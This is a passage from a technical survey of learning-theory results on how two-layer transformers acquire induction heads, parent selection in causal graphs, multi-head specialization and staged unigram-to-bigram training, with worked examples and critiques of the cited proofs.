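where μ̂(c) is the frequency of c in the sequence. The first term is the in-context unigram predictor. The first layer affects the loss only through the second term. If position i attends more to position j, and j holds the query token b, the prediction shifts towards whatever token i holds. This lowers the loss if that token tends to be the right answer.

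To get the gradient, differentiate the loss with respect to aᵢⱼ, average over sequences, and replace μ̂ with μ, which is accurate when the sequence is long:

−∂L/∂aᵢⱼ ≈ (β₀/(mT)) gᵢⱼ

gᵢⱼ = E_π { Σ_b,c [π(c | b)/μ(c)] P(zⱼ = b, zᵢ = c | π) } − 1

The ratio π(c | b)/μ(c) is above one when c appears as a child of b more often than it would by chance. The score gᵢⱼ is therefore high when the tokens at j and i look like a parent-child pair from the same table. The gradient contains information about each sequence's table because the query and target are also a parent-child pair from that table.

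The softmax in the first layer turns this into a competition within each row:

−∂L/∂W₁(i, j) ≈ (β₀/(mT)) aᵢⱼ (gᵢⱼ − Σₖ aᵢₖgᵢₖ)

An entry grows when its score is above the row's current weighted average.

At the true parent, the joint probability P(zⱼ = b, zᵢ = c | π) equals μ(b)π(c | b), so

gᵢ,ₚ₍ᵢ₎ = E_π { Σ_b,c μ(b) π(c | b)² / μ(c) } − 1

This is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, given π. For two random variables Y and Z, the chi-squared mutual information is

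I(Y; Z) = Σ P(y, z)² / [P(y)P(z)] − 1

It is zero when Y and Z are independent and grows with the dependence between them.

### Why the parent's entry grows fastest

For any other position j earlier than i, the score is not a mutual information, but two inequalities show that it is smaller than the parent's. For a fixed table π, the score can be rewritten as

gᵢⱼ(π) = Σ_b,c [μ(b)π(c | b) − μ(b)μ(c)] [P(zⱼ = b, zᵢ = c) − μ(b)μ(c)] / [μ(b)μ(c)]

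The first bracket is how far a parent-child pair departs from independence, and the second is how far the pair at j and i does. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here, those sums are the two mutual informations:

gᵢⱼ(π) ≤ √[I(zᵢ; zₚ₍ᵢ₎) I(zᵢ; zⱼ)] ≤ ½ I(zᵢ; zₚ₍ᵢ₎) + ½ I(zᵢ; zⱼ)

The second inequality is the data processing inequality. If W is related to Z only through Y, then I(W; Z) is at most I(Y; Z). Position j comes before i, so it cannot be a descendant of i, and any path between them in the graph goes through p(i). The token at j therefore carries no more information about zᵢ than the parent's token does, so I(zᵢ; zⱼ) ≤ I(zᵢ; zₚ₍ᵢ₎). The two inequalities together give gᵢⱼ ≤ gᵢ,ₚ₍ᵢ₎.

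Gradient descent needs a strict lead, because the approximations in the gradient introduce errors. Each extra step along the graph shrinks the mutual information by at least a factor α, the largest total variation distance between two rows of π. As *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) explains, this number, known as Dobrushin's coefficient, bounds the shrinkage for every f-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between distributions that includes the chi-squared divergence. The lower bound on transition probabilities gives α ≤ 1 − δ. The condition that parents are informative gives a mutual information of at least δ²/m at the parent. The parent's lead is therefore at least

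½ (1 − α) I(zᵢ; zₚ₍ᵢ₎) ≥ δ³/(2m)

The error in the scores is of order 1/√T_eff, so the sequence has to be long enough to make it smaller than this lead.

The data processing inequality does not rule out a position attending to itself. For a given table, the score for j = i is Σ_b π(b | b) − 1, which is positive if tokens tend to repeat, but its expected value is zero under the assumption that transition probabilities average 1/m. Positions in separate trees are independent given π, so their scores are also zero. At a root, every score is zero and attention stays close to even.

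The parent keeps its lead as W₁ changes, because W₁ has almost no effect on the scores while β₀ is tiny. Each row therefore learns its parent independently of the others. The attention weight on the parent rises to 1 − O(1/T) within O(T² log T / (ηβ₀)) steps, where η is the learning rate. Throughout this stage, the predictions stay within about β₀ of the token frequencies, so the loss barely changes while the first layer learns the whole graph.

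### A two-state example

Suppose there are two tokens and each position's parent is the one before it. In each sequence, a token repeats its predecessor with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ is +0.8 or −0.8 with equal chance, so half the sequences repeat the previous token 90% of the time and the other half repeat it 10% of the time. The transition matrix has eigenvalues 1 and λ, and both tokens have a long-run frequency of one half.

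Two positions k steps apart hold the same token with probability (1 + λᵏ)/2. Each of the two equal pairs therefore has probability (1 + λᵏ)/4, and each of the two unequal pairs has probability (1 − λᵏ)/4. The ratio π(c | b)/μ(c) is 1 + λ for an equal pair and 1 − λ for an unequal one. The score for a given λ is

2 · (1 + λ)(1 + λᵏ)/4 + 2 · (1 − λ)(1 − λᵏ)/4 − 1 = λᵏ⁺¹

The gradient averages this over the two values of λ.

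| Lag k | Score if λ = 0.8 | Score if λ = −0.8 | Mean score | Mutual information, λ²ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (itself) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

The parent has the highest score and is the only earlier position where the score equals the mutual information. The mean score is zero at even lags, so the second-highest score is at lag 3 rather than lag 2. The parent's score exceeds it by 0.23, more than a hundred times the minimum of about 0.002 that the theorem guarantees for δ just under 0.2 and m = 2.

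At position 5, attention starts at one fifth on each of the five positions, and the average score is 0.21. Apart from the common factor β₀/(mT), the parent's entry grows at (0.64 − 0.21)/5 = 0.086 and the lag-3 entry at 0.040, while the other three entries fall at 0.042, so attention to lag 3 also rises at first. The lag-3 entry starts to fall once the parent has enough attention to bring the weighted average above the lag-3 score of 0.41.

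The example also shows why the prior has to be balanced. If λ were always +0.8, the score at lag 0 would be 0.80, higher than the parent's 0.64, and each position would learn to attend to itself.

### The Chow-Liu algorithm

In 1968, Chow and Liu published what is now a standard statistical method for finding a tree of dependencies. It computes the mutual information between every pair of variables and picks the tree whose edges have the highest total. When the order of the variables is known, as it is here, the method links each position to the earlier position with which it has the most mutual information. A position that has no mutual information with any earlier position is a root. In the first stage, gradient descent finds the same links without computing all these mutual informations, because its scores are highest at the same earlier positions.

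However, the mutual information has to be conditional on π. In the two-state example, if we pooled all the sequences, neighbouring tokens would match exactly half the time, as if they were independent. Tokens two places apart would match 82% of the time, because λ² is 0.64 for either value of λ. On the pooled data, the Chow-Liu algorithm would connect each position to its grandparent. Gradient descent avoids this error because it compares each pair with the query and target from the same sequence. This multiplies the correlation λᵏ by another λ, so the score is λᵏ⁺¹.

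### How the second stage sharpens the match

After the first stage, almost every position with a parent has a copy of its parent's token, but the second layer still weights all positions nearly equally. The second stage increases the weight on matching positions. Because the prior treats all tokens alike, every diagonal entry of W₂ grows by the same amount, and so does the gap between diagonal and off-diagonal entries. A single number β therefore describes the whole matrix.

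The gradient for β is also approximately a measure of dependence, a weighted sum of f-divergences between the rows of π and μ. It is positive because the parent's token is informative. In a very long chain from the two-state example with λ = 0.8, half the positions have a predecessor that matches the query, and the model's probability that the query token repeats is

(0.9 e^β + 0.1) / (e^β + 1)

| β | Predicted probability of a repeat | Loss |
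|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.325 |

The correct probability is 0.9 and the lowest possible loss is 0.325. The losses are the same for λ = −0.8. Nearly all of the drop in loss therefore comes in the second stage, although the second layer could not make these predictions without the graph the first layer learned.

The proof guarantees that β keeps growing until e^β is of order T_eff^(1/12), up to logarithmic factors. Beyond that point, its bound on the sampling error is too large to establish the sign of the gradient. For a chain of a million tokens, e^β would be only about 3 at that point, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is one reason the bound on the loss is weak, and it reflects the method of proof more than any observed limit on training.

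### Where the argument stops

The proof freezes one layer while the other trains. It also starts with an output matrix that already copies tokens, which had to develop first in the work of Bietti and colleagues and of Muşat and colleagues. The full models that Nichani and colleagues trained from zero learned the same circuit without this help, but the theorem does not explain how. Its assumptions also don't fit those experiments well. In the main runs, the prior made most transition probabilities smaller than 0.01, so δ would have to be extremely small. Simplified models are still common in this area. For example, *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) also derives its guarantees for a disentangled two-layer model and artificial Markov data.

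The theorem also uses the population loss. Nichani and colleagues sketch a finite-sample version that needs on the order of T_eff log T training sequences. Sampling noise breaks the symmetry that reduced W₂ to a single number, so this version replaces the second stage with one large step on fresh data. It also trains on the true transition probabilities for each query, whereas ordinary training would use only one sampled target per sequence.

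The sequence has to be long compared with the alphabet, so that token frequencies within it are close to μ. Bietti and colleagues' theorem instead requires the sequence to be short compared with the alphabet.

In the reduced model, first-layer attention depends only on position, so the graph must be the same in every sequence. Even for a Markov chain, the first layer learns each position's parent separately rather than learning "attend to the previous position" as a general rule. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies tasks in which the causal structure varies and the model has to select the right one from context.

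Finally, each token can have only one parent. If tokens have several parents, the first layer needs several heads, and a proof has to explain how heads that start out alike learn to attend to different parents. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) approaches this case with a training objective based on a modified form of mutual information.

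## Tokens with several parents and the division of work among heads

Suppose each token's parents are the two tokens before it, and the sequence so far is A B C B B A A B. C, B and A have each followed B once, so an in-context bigram predictor gives each a probability of one third. But only C has followed the pair A B, so a network that matches pairs predicts C.

An obvious design has two heads in the first layer, one for each parent. The heads must start with different weights to learn different parents. If they start with the same weights, and later layers read their outputs in the same way, swapping them changes nothing on any sequence, so both receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical. Sampling noise does not separate them, because they train on the same examples.

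### One head for each parent

Nichani and colleagues constructed a two-layer solution for data in which every token except the roots has k parents. The first layer has k heads. At each position before the last, each head copies in a different parent of the token there. At the last position, the heads instead copy the parents of the token that the network has to predict. The second layer compares these k tokens with the k tokens stored at each earlier position, attends equally to the positions where all k match, and averages the tokens there.

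An attention score is a sum of dot products, so each matching parent can add an amount β to it. A full match scores kβ, and a position with one mismatch scores (k − 1)β. If the alphabet has m tokens and all combinations of parents are equally common, the share of attention on full matches is

[e^β / (e^β + m − 1)]^k

For three tokens and two parents, this is 0.62 at β = 2 and 0.97 at β = 5.

Nichani and colleagues trained transformers on three graphs, two with two parents per token and one with three. In each case, every first-layer head learned a different set of parents, as in the construction. They did not analyze how training breaks the symmetry between the heads.

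### A feed-forward layer that selects parents

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved a convergence theorem for tokens with several parents. In their data, the parents of each token are at n fixed lags, the same at every position, and each sequence has its own transition table with no entry below some γ > 0. The network reads T tokens and predicts the next one. It has four parts:

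1. The first attention layer has M heads, where M is larger than the longest parental lag. Each head has one trainable weight per lag from 1 to M, and its attention does not depend on the tokens.
2. A feed-forward layer combines the outputs of the heads. It has a trainable weight c_S for every set S of at most D heads.
3. Normalization turns these weights into shares p_S = c_S²/C, where C is the sum of all the squared weights.
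4. The second attention layer has one trainable number, a. A blank position T + 1 provides the query.

If head h copies the token at lag h, the second layer gives position i the score

sᵢ = Σ_S p_S · 1[positions i and T + 1 have the same tokens at every lag in S]

and an attention weight proportional to exp(a sᵢ). The feed-forward layer multiplies the matches within a set, so a partial match on S adds nothing for that set. When one set has the whole share and a is large, the network averages the earlier tokens whose predecessors at those lags match the current ones. Chen and colleagues call this a generalized induction head. If there is no match, it returns the average of the earlier tokens.

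### Information against complexity

Training starts with a very small a, so the second layer's attention is almost uniform. Under gradient flow, the feed-forward weights then follow

d(log c_S²)/dt ≈ (4a/C) Ĩ(S) − f

where f is the same for every set. The set with the largest Ĩ(S) therefore grows fastest. Let z_S stand for the tokens at the lags in S, and let μ(c) again be the long-run frequency of token c. Then

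Ĩ(S) = E { P(z_S) [ Σ_c P(c | z_S)²/μ(c) − 1 ] }

Without the factor P(z_S), this would be the chi-squared mutual information I(S) between the tokens at those lags and the next token. The extra factor is the frequency of each combination of tokens. Adding a lag can increase the information, but it also makes exact matches rarer. If all combinations are equally common,

log Ĩ(S) = log I(S) − |S| log m

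so an additional lag must multiply the information by more than m to be worth including. A set that contains all the true parents and something else always scores lower than the parents alone, because the extra tokens add no information.

For a small example, call the two possible tokens +1 and −1, and let the parents be at lags 1 and 2. If the token at lag 1 is y and the token at lag 2 is z, the next token is +1 with probability

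(1 + bz + cyz)/2

The sizes of b and c are fixed, with |b| + |c| < 1, but their signs vary at random between sequences. The number b measures what z predicts by itself, and c measures what only the pair predicts. The scores below are for three heads and sets of at most two lags.

| Lags in S | Ĩ(S) | b = 0.8, c = 0.1 | b = 0.3, c = 0.6 | b = 0, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
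| 2 | b²/2 | **0.32** | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | c⁴/2 | 0.00 | 0.06 | **0.33** |
| 1 and 2 | (b² + c²)/4 | 0.16 | **0.11** | 0.20 |
| 1 and 3 | c²(b² + c²)/4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | (b² + b²c² + c⁴)/4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The criterion selects both parents only in the middle case. When c is small, it drops lag 1, which reduces accuracy only slightly. In the last case, it selects lag 3, which is not a parent. Each token in that case is usually the product of the previous two, up to a sign, and applying this rule twice shows that tokens tend to repeat every three places.

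That choice raises the lowest possible loss from 0.20 to 0.31 nats, because a model that uses lag 3 alone can predict the next token with a probability of only 0.905, compared with 0.95 for one that uses both parents. Chen and colleagues justify the penalty on large sets by noting that exact matches may be too rare in a short sequence to give good estimates. But Ĩ does not depend on T, so the penalty remains even when the sequence is long enough to estimate every combination well.

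Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may select only some of the parents, or informative tokens that are not parents. They identify two cases where it selects exactly the parents, provided that all combinations are equally common. In the first, there is only one parent. In the second, the feed-forward layer can use only sets of exactly n lags.

### Three training stages

The theorem trains the parts separately, for a sufficiently long sequence:

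1. The feed-forward weights train first, and the share of the best set S* approaches one exponentially fast.
2. The first layer's lag weights train next. Each head in S* concentrates on its own lag, and the attention it gives to other lags shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to time.
3. Finally, a grows, quickly at first and then slowly, until it reaches (log T)/8.

The second stage extends the argument for a single parent to sets of parents. For head h, the gradient towards its own lag is proportional to 2Ĩ(S*). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient towards another lag i is proportional to at most Ĩ(S*) plus the score of the set with i in place of h. Since S* has the highest score, the gradient is largest towards the head's own lag.

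At the end of the third stage, a matching position has T^(1/8) times the attention weight of a non-matching one. For a million tokens, this factor is only 5.6, so this guarantee is also weak at realistic lengths.

The theorem does not explain how the heads divide up the parents, because it assumes that head h already prefers lag h. This condition is strict, although Chen and colleagues describe it as slightly breaking the symmetry. With three heads and three lags, each head must start with almost 99% of its attention on its own lag, whatever the data. In their simulation, each head started with about 91%. Training then selects a set of heads and sharpens their attention.

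Chen and colleagues expected the same stages to appear without freezing, because the three parts converge at very different speeds. They tested this by training everything together on sequences of 100 tokens with parents at lags 1 and 2. At first, the wrong set (lags 2 and 3) had the largest share. The correct set later overtook it and the loss dropped sharply, but the correct set's share only reached about 0.6.

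### Heads that start nearly alike

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* examines heads with no assigned lags. In its main experiment, the next token depends on three groups of four lags, and more recent groups matter more. The rule is the same in every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights and needs only one attention layer.

The three heads divided the groups among themselves gradually. At step 60, all three attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. In a simplified version of the model whose attention weights all started at exactly zero, the heads learned one group and then stopped. When the groups were equally important, the model learned one first and then the other two together.

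To explain this, the researchers analyzed a regression version of the task under gradient flow on the population loss. Let sₖ be the attention weights of head k and Vₖ its value matrix. The target G and the prediction P are both sums of products of a value matrix and an attention vector, and the heads follow

dVₖ/dt = (G − P) sₖ

dsₖ/dt = Π(sₖ)² Vₖᵀ (G − P),  where Π(s) = diag(s) − ssᵀ

The error G − P is the same for every head, and its largest component is at first the most important feature. Heads that start nearly alike therefore all move towards that feature, and each of the h heads ends up with 1/h of it. The largest component of the remaining error is then the next feature. But Π is zero for a head that attends to a single position, so the attention weights can change only very slowly, and training is near a saddle.

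The value matrices are not held back in this way. One head's value matrix starts to grow in the direction of the second feature while the head still attends to the first feature's position. This adds an unwanted term to the prediction, which the other heads cancel by learning the opposite sign. The cancellation fades as the first head's attention moves to the new position. The researchers found the same opposite signs in a small transformer trained on the original task.

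Two theorems cover the phase in which the heads share a feature, and two cover the phase in which they specialize.

| Phase | Theorem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 1 | Identical heads that start with the strongest alignment to the dominant feature converge to it. |
| Sharing | 2 | Heads that start within a distance ε of that symmetric path stay within √ε of it, for a time proportional to log(1/ε). |
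| Specializing | 3 | If one head has begun to leave and the others still share the first feature, the heads stay close to a simplified system of three equations for a limited time. |
| Specializing | 4 | If the other heads adjust instantly, the departing head converges to the second feature. |

Theorem 4 also requires the departing head to start with a lead towards the second feature and never to return to the first. All four theorems assume uncorrelated inputs, orthogonal feature matrices of different sizes, and one position per group. Each phase has its own starting conditions, and the theorems do not prove that the end of the first phase satisfies those of the second.

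### Why one head can be enough

A transformer can also handle several parents without a separate head for each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match the last k tokens for any k, and so represent an in-context n-gram predictor for any n. The best earlier constructions needed either k heads in the first layer or a third layer.

The single first-layer head attends to the previous k tokens, with weights proportional to 3 for the most recent, 9 for the one before it, and so on up to 3^k for the oldest. Its output is a weighted mixture that encodes both the tokens and their order. With k = 2, for example, A followed by B gives ¾A + ¼B, while B followed by A gives ¼A + ¾B.

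The key at an earlier position n must be a mixture of the k tokens before n, but the query at the last position must include that position's own token. The feed-forward layer converts the first kind of mixture into the second. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the total weight, so a threshold can isolate it. The layer then subtracts that token, adds the current one and rescales the result. The second attention layer compares the query and key by the cosine of the angle between them, which is one only for an exact match.

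This saves heads but requires precision. The pairs A B and A A have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so an exact match leads by only 0.05, and attention scores must be very large to separate the two. As k grows, the weight on the most recent token shrinks to about 2/3^k. The paper accordingly estimates that on the order of log T + k bits per weight are enough.

The researchers also trained such a model on chains with three parents per token. The first layer's attention increased with lag up to lag 3 and then fell to zero, much as in the construction. Their theorem about gradient descent applies only to chains with one parent per token and assumes that the feed-forward layer already works correctly. The analysis covers two-stage training of only the first layer's position weights and a single number in the second layer. An appendix perturbatively analyzes a version with two first-layer heads for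 any k, but the full learning dynamics for more than one parent remain open.

### How the optimizer changes the order

With several heads, the order in which they learn also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that developers have used for models such as DeepSeek-V4. A gradient matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S gives the size of the gradient in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Ordinary gradient descent moves further in directions where the gradient is larger. Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ, which has the same size in every direction. The paper's theorem uses a simplified version, Spectral GD, which computes UVᵀ exactly and has no momentum.

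The model is one layer of linear attention (attention without softmax), trained to perform linear regression from examples in the context. Each head learns one direction of the input data, and λ is the variance along that direction. With long contexts, the product of the head's value, key and query weights has to reach 1/λ. If all three weights start at a small size w₀, gradient flow takes about 1/(λ²w₀) time to get there. Under Spectral GD in continuous time, each weight grows at a constant rate, so the product grows as t³ and reaches 1/λ at a time proportional to λ^(−1/3).

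For example, suppose the variances are 2 and 1 and w₀ is 0.01. Under gradient flow, the first head finishes at about time 25, when the second head's weights have grown only from 0.010 to 0.013. Under Spectral GD, the second head's weights have reached 79% of their final size when the first head finishes. The heads grow together, although the one with the larger variance still finishes slightly earlier.

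The theorem assumes as many heads as input dimensions, with each head aligned to a different direction from the start. Like the theorem of Chen and colleagues, it therefore does not explain how heads come to have different roles. It also may not hold for softmax attention, for which *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* reports the same progression from sharing to specialization with different optimizers.

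Dragutinović and colleagues compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with the full Muon optimizer on a two-layer softmax transformer with two heads per layer. The model had to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed amount. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. The model trained with gradient descent predicted the unseen step almost as well as the step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. The gradient-descent model also relied more on one head than the Muon model did. This fits the theory, but the study compared only the final weights, so it does not show the order in which the heads learned.

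## Why simpler predictors are learned before induction

A whole model can pass through a series of increasingly accurate predictors, just as heads can learn features one at a time. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) observed this on the in-context Markov chain task in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on 100-token sequences, mostly from chains with two or three possible tokens. They drew each row of each transition table uniformly at random from all probability distributions. The models first gave every token the same probability. They soon matched the in-context unigram predictor, stayed close to it for a long time, and then switched quickly to the in-context bigram predictor.

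To identify these stages, Edelman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of each predictor using the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. During the plateau, the model was much closer to the unigram predictor than to the bigram one. At the second drop in loss, it moved away from the unigram predictor and towards the bigram one, and by the end its attention patterns were those of an induction circuit. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the drops came at different times. One-layer models never did noticeably better than the unigram predictor, even with eight times as much training. On trigram chains, where the next token depends on the last two, models with three heads per layer went through unigram, bigram and trigram stages in turn.

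### The height of each plateau

Suppose A follows A with probability 0.9 and B follows B with probability 0.6. In the long run, A makes up 80% of the tokens. If the sequence is long enough for accurate counts, the three predictors have the following losses.

| Predictor | Probability of A after A | Probability of A after B | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| In-context unigram | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
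| In-context bigram | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.395 |

The unigram loss is the entropy of the token frequencies, −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2. The bigram loss is the average entropy of the two rows, 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.673, and no predictor can do better on this chain. The gap of 0.106 between the two losses is the Shannon mutual information between neighbouring tokens.

The training loss is an average over many chains. For two tokens and transition matrix rows drawn uniformly at random, it is about 0.69 for the uniform predictor, 0.56 for the unigram predictor and 0.48 for the bigram predictor. The unigram and bigram losses are higher on shorter sequences because the counts are noisier. With larger alphabets, Edelman and colleagues needed sequences of 200 tokens to separate these two losses enough for the unigram stage to be visible.

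### Why the unigram predictor comes first

The unigram predictor needs only trained output weights. Untrained attention takes a plain average of the tokens, so once the output weights have been trained to copy, the model can predict each token according to its frequency. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues for associative recall, only γ has grown at this stage. With 100 pairs, this lowers the loss by just 0.5%, because every label in the context is equally likely to be the answer. In a Markov chain, some tokens are more frequent than others, so the same change clearly lowers the loss.

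Edelman and colleagues analyze what happens next in a linear model that can copy tokens from the start. Its score for token c at position p is

f_p(c) = Σᵢ 1[zᵢ = c] Σ_ℓ v(ℓ) W(z_p, zᵢ₋ℓ)

where i runs over the positions up to p. The number v(ℓ) is the first layer's weight on the token ℓ places back, and W(b, b′) is the second layer's score for a current token b and a retrieved token b′. The model has no softmax, so its scores are weighted counts. It can represent both predictors:

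- If v(0) = 1, every other v(ℓ) is zero and every entry of W is 1, the score is the number of times c has appeared. This is the unigram solution.
- If v(1) = 1, every other v(ℓ) is zero and W is the identity matrix, the score is the number of times c has followed the current token. This is the bigram solution.

The analysis covers chains with two tokens and a margin loss, which penalizes a wrong token unless its score is at least Δ below the correct one's. Edelman and colleagues make Δ so large that the penalty always applies, which makes the loss linear in the scores. All weights start at the same small value w₀. After one step with learning rate η on sequences of length T, they have grown by approximately

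ΔW(b, b) = 0.045 · ηw₀T²/6

ΔW(b, b′) = 0.011 · ηw₀T²/6  for b ≠ b′

Δv(ℓ) = 0.114 · ηw₀(T − ℓ)²/(2T)

The second layer therefore immediately starts moving towards the identity matrix, with matching tokens gaining four times as much as mismatched ones. This preference for matches comes from token frequencies. In a sequence that is mostly A, the current token, the retrieved token and the next token are all likely to be A, so matches tend to coincide with correct predictions.

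The first layer does not yet learn to find the previous token. While W is uniform, which token the first layer retrieves makes no difference, and each v(ℓ) only scales a count. The factor 0.114 is the average probability across chains that two distant tokens in the same sequence match, minus one half. The gain is largest for ℓ = 0, the token itself, and is only 2% smaller for ℓ = 1 when T is 100.

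In the second step, W already favours matches, which adds a new term to the gradient for v(ℓ). For long sequences this term is proportional to 0.125 at ℓ = 1 and 0.102 at ℓ = 0, so v becomes largest at the previous token. (The paper's appendix has a sign error in part of the first number, but the ordering holds after correction.) The term also favours odd values of ℓ over even ones, as the gradient did in the two-state example for the causal graph task. Although only ℓ = 1 is useful, Edelman and colleagues found the same preference for odd distances in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss.

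Edelman and colleagues also prove that two steps can be enough to reach the bigram solution under special conditions. The second step uses only chains in which both tokens repeat with the same probability, close to one half, and weight decay erases the previous weights. They suggest that the learning rates in this result might explain why the second phase of training takes longer, but the main text and the proof are inconsistent about which step needs the larger rate.

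These calculations suggest how a model could settle on unigram predictions. If W changes slowly, it stays nearly uniform while the first layer develops a slight preference for ℓ = 0, and that combination resembles the unigram solution. But when Edelman and colleagues trained the linear model, it spent little or no time near the unigram predictor. The analysis is therefore a better explanation of the order in which the layers learn than of the long plateau.

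### Whether the unigram stage delays induction

To test whether the unigram solution slows training down, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on a range of two-token chains. At one extreme, the two rows of the transition table are nearly the same, so the unigram predictor is close to optimal. At the other, both tokens repeat with nearly the same probability, so they are about equally common and their counts are almost useless for prediction. They evaluated every model on the original distribution of chains. Models trained on chains with uninformative counts learned much faster and had no long plateau.

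The gradient calculation gives a possible reason. When both tokens repeat with exactly the same probability, the factor that was 0.114 becomes zero, and the first layer loses its strong initial preference for ℓ = 0. The second layer still learns to prefer matches.

However, these chains also increase the bigram predictor's advantage over the unigram predictor. On the original two-token chains, the advantage is about 0.08 nats on average. If both tokens repeat with the same uniformly random probability, it is 0.19 nats. Some of the speed-up may therefore come from a stronger training signal for the induction circuit, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of removing the unigram solution.

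Edelman and colleagues claim only that the unigram solution may delay the final one, and they contrast this with work by Abbe and colleagues in which simple partial solutions speed up learning. Both effects could occur here. A transformer that has to learn copying needs the same output weights for unigram prediction and for induction, so at least part of what it learns in the first stage helps in the second.

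### Points where the gradient nearly vanishes

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus by calculating the gradient at the simpler predictors. They prove that for every k < n, some set of weights that computes the in-context k-gram predictor is a near-stationary point, where the gradient of the population loss is close to zero. The theorem covers n-gram chains of any order and alphabet size.

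For any weight θ, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = E { Σ_c [p_θ(c) − p(c)] · ∂ log p_θ(c)/∂θ }

where p_θ(c) is the model's probability for token c and p(c) is the true one. In the chain from the table, the unigram predictor's probability for A is 0.1 too low after A and 0.4 too high after B. Since 80% of tokens are A, these errors average to zero: 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. A small change to a weight can therefore lower the loss only if it affects the predictions after A and after B differently.

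The same argument works for longer histories. The gradient is zero if two conditions hold:

- The model predicts the exact probabilities given the last k − 1 tokens.
- The effect of any small weight change on the log-probabilities depends only on those tokens and the sequence's transition table.

Varre and colleagues construct weights that approximately meet both conditions in a simplified disentangled transformer. The first layer has n − 1 heads that attend by position, and the second has one head. For the k-gram predictor, the first k − 1 heads copy the tokens at lags 1 to k − 1. The other heads have zero value matrices, and the second layer ignores their outputs. To use one more token of history, the model would need both a nonzero value matrix in one of these heads and a second layer that uses that head's output. Either change alone leaves the model's predictions the same, so neither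 set of weights receives a gradient.

The size of the gradient at this point is at most of order

√c · E‖p_k − p̂_k‖² + T√c · e^(−c)

where c is the scale of the attention scores, p_k is the true distribution given the last k − 1 tokens, and p̂_k is its estimate from counts in a sequence of length T. The first term reflects the limited data in each sequence. The second reflects the small amount of attention that goes to positions that do not match. The gradient vanishes in the limit where both T and c go to infinity, for example with c proportional to T.

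Varre and colleagues state that the first term falls exponentially with T. The squared error of a frequency estimate normally falls only as 1/T, which would make the first term of order 1/√T when c is proportional to T. The gradient would still vanish, but much more slowly, so the result is less informative about short sequences.

The theorem does not explain how training leaves these points. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature of the loss or noise in the gradient eventually moves the model away, but they do not analyze either effect or estimate how long a plateau lasts. They also do not prove that training comes close to these points.

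The theorem also does not determine the order of the stages. Under certain assumptions, the result extends to predictors that use any subset of the last n − 1 tokens, such as only the token two places back. Varre and colleagues note that, with a uniform prior over transition tables, recent tokens are no more important than older ones within that range. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to use the previous token first.

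Varre and colleagues trained the simplified model on trigram chains with a five-token vocabulary and sequences of length 32. Both first-layer heads initially averaged all earlier positions. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram predictor. One head then shifted to the token before that, so the heads went from sharing a target to specializing, as in the earlier case with several parents. On 4-gram chains, the loss plateaus matched the losses of the lower-order predictors. They also cite findings by Nguyen that language models match simple n-gram rules early in training and more complex ones later.

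### A fixed rule learned alongside induction

The predictors so far all use counts from the present sequence. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, analyze a task that combines induction with a fixed rule stored in the weights. The tokens x₁ to x_L are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the target has two components:

y₁ = [r/(1 + r)] · x_L₋₂

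y₂ = [1/(1 + r)] · Σₛ aₛxₛ,  with aₛ proportional to exp(w²x_L xₛ₋₁)

The first component is a fixed 4-gram rule that copies the token two places before the last one. The second component is a soft version of induction that gives more weight to tokens whose predecessors match x_L. r sets the relative size of the two components, and w sets how selective the matching is. Wang and colleagues chose a 4-gram rule because a previous-token head already makes the last two tokens available at the final position, so a 2-gram or 3-gram rule would be too easy.

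The reduced model has six trainable numbers. In the first stage of training, the first layer trains alone until it becomes a perfect previous-token head. In the second stage, the second layer trains under gradient flow on the squared loss, with every weight starting at a small value σ. One of its heads attends by position and learns the fixed rule, while the other compares tokens and learns induction. This stage has four phases when sequences are long, σ is small, r is not too small, and w is not too large.

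| Phase | Fixed rule | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Partial learning | loss falls to 1% of its initial value or less, in a time that does not grow with L | at least 99% of the initial loss remains |
| Plateau | already mostly learned | loss falls by less than 1% |
| Emergence | already mostly learned | loss falls to 1% of its plateau value |
| Convergence | remaining loss falls at least as fast as 1/t | remaining loss falls exponentially |

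The plateau ends after a time of order

(1 + r)² L log(1/σ) / w²

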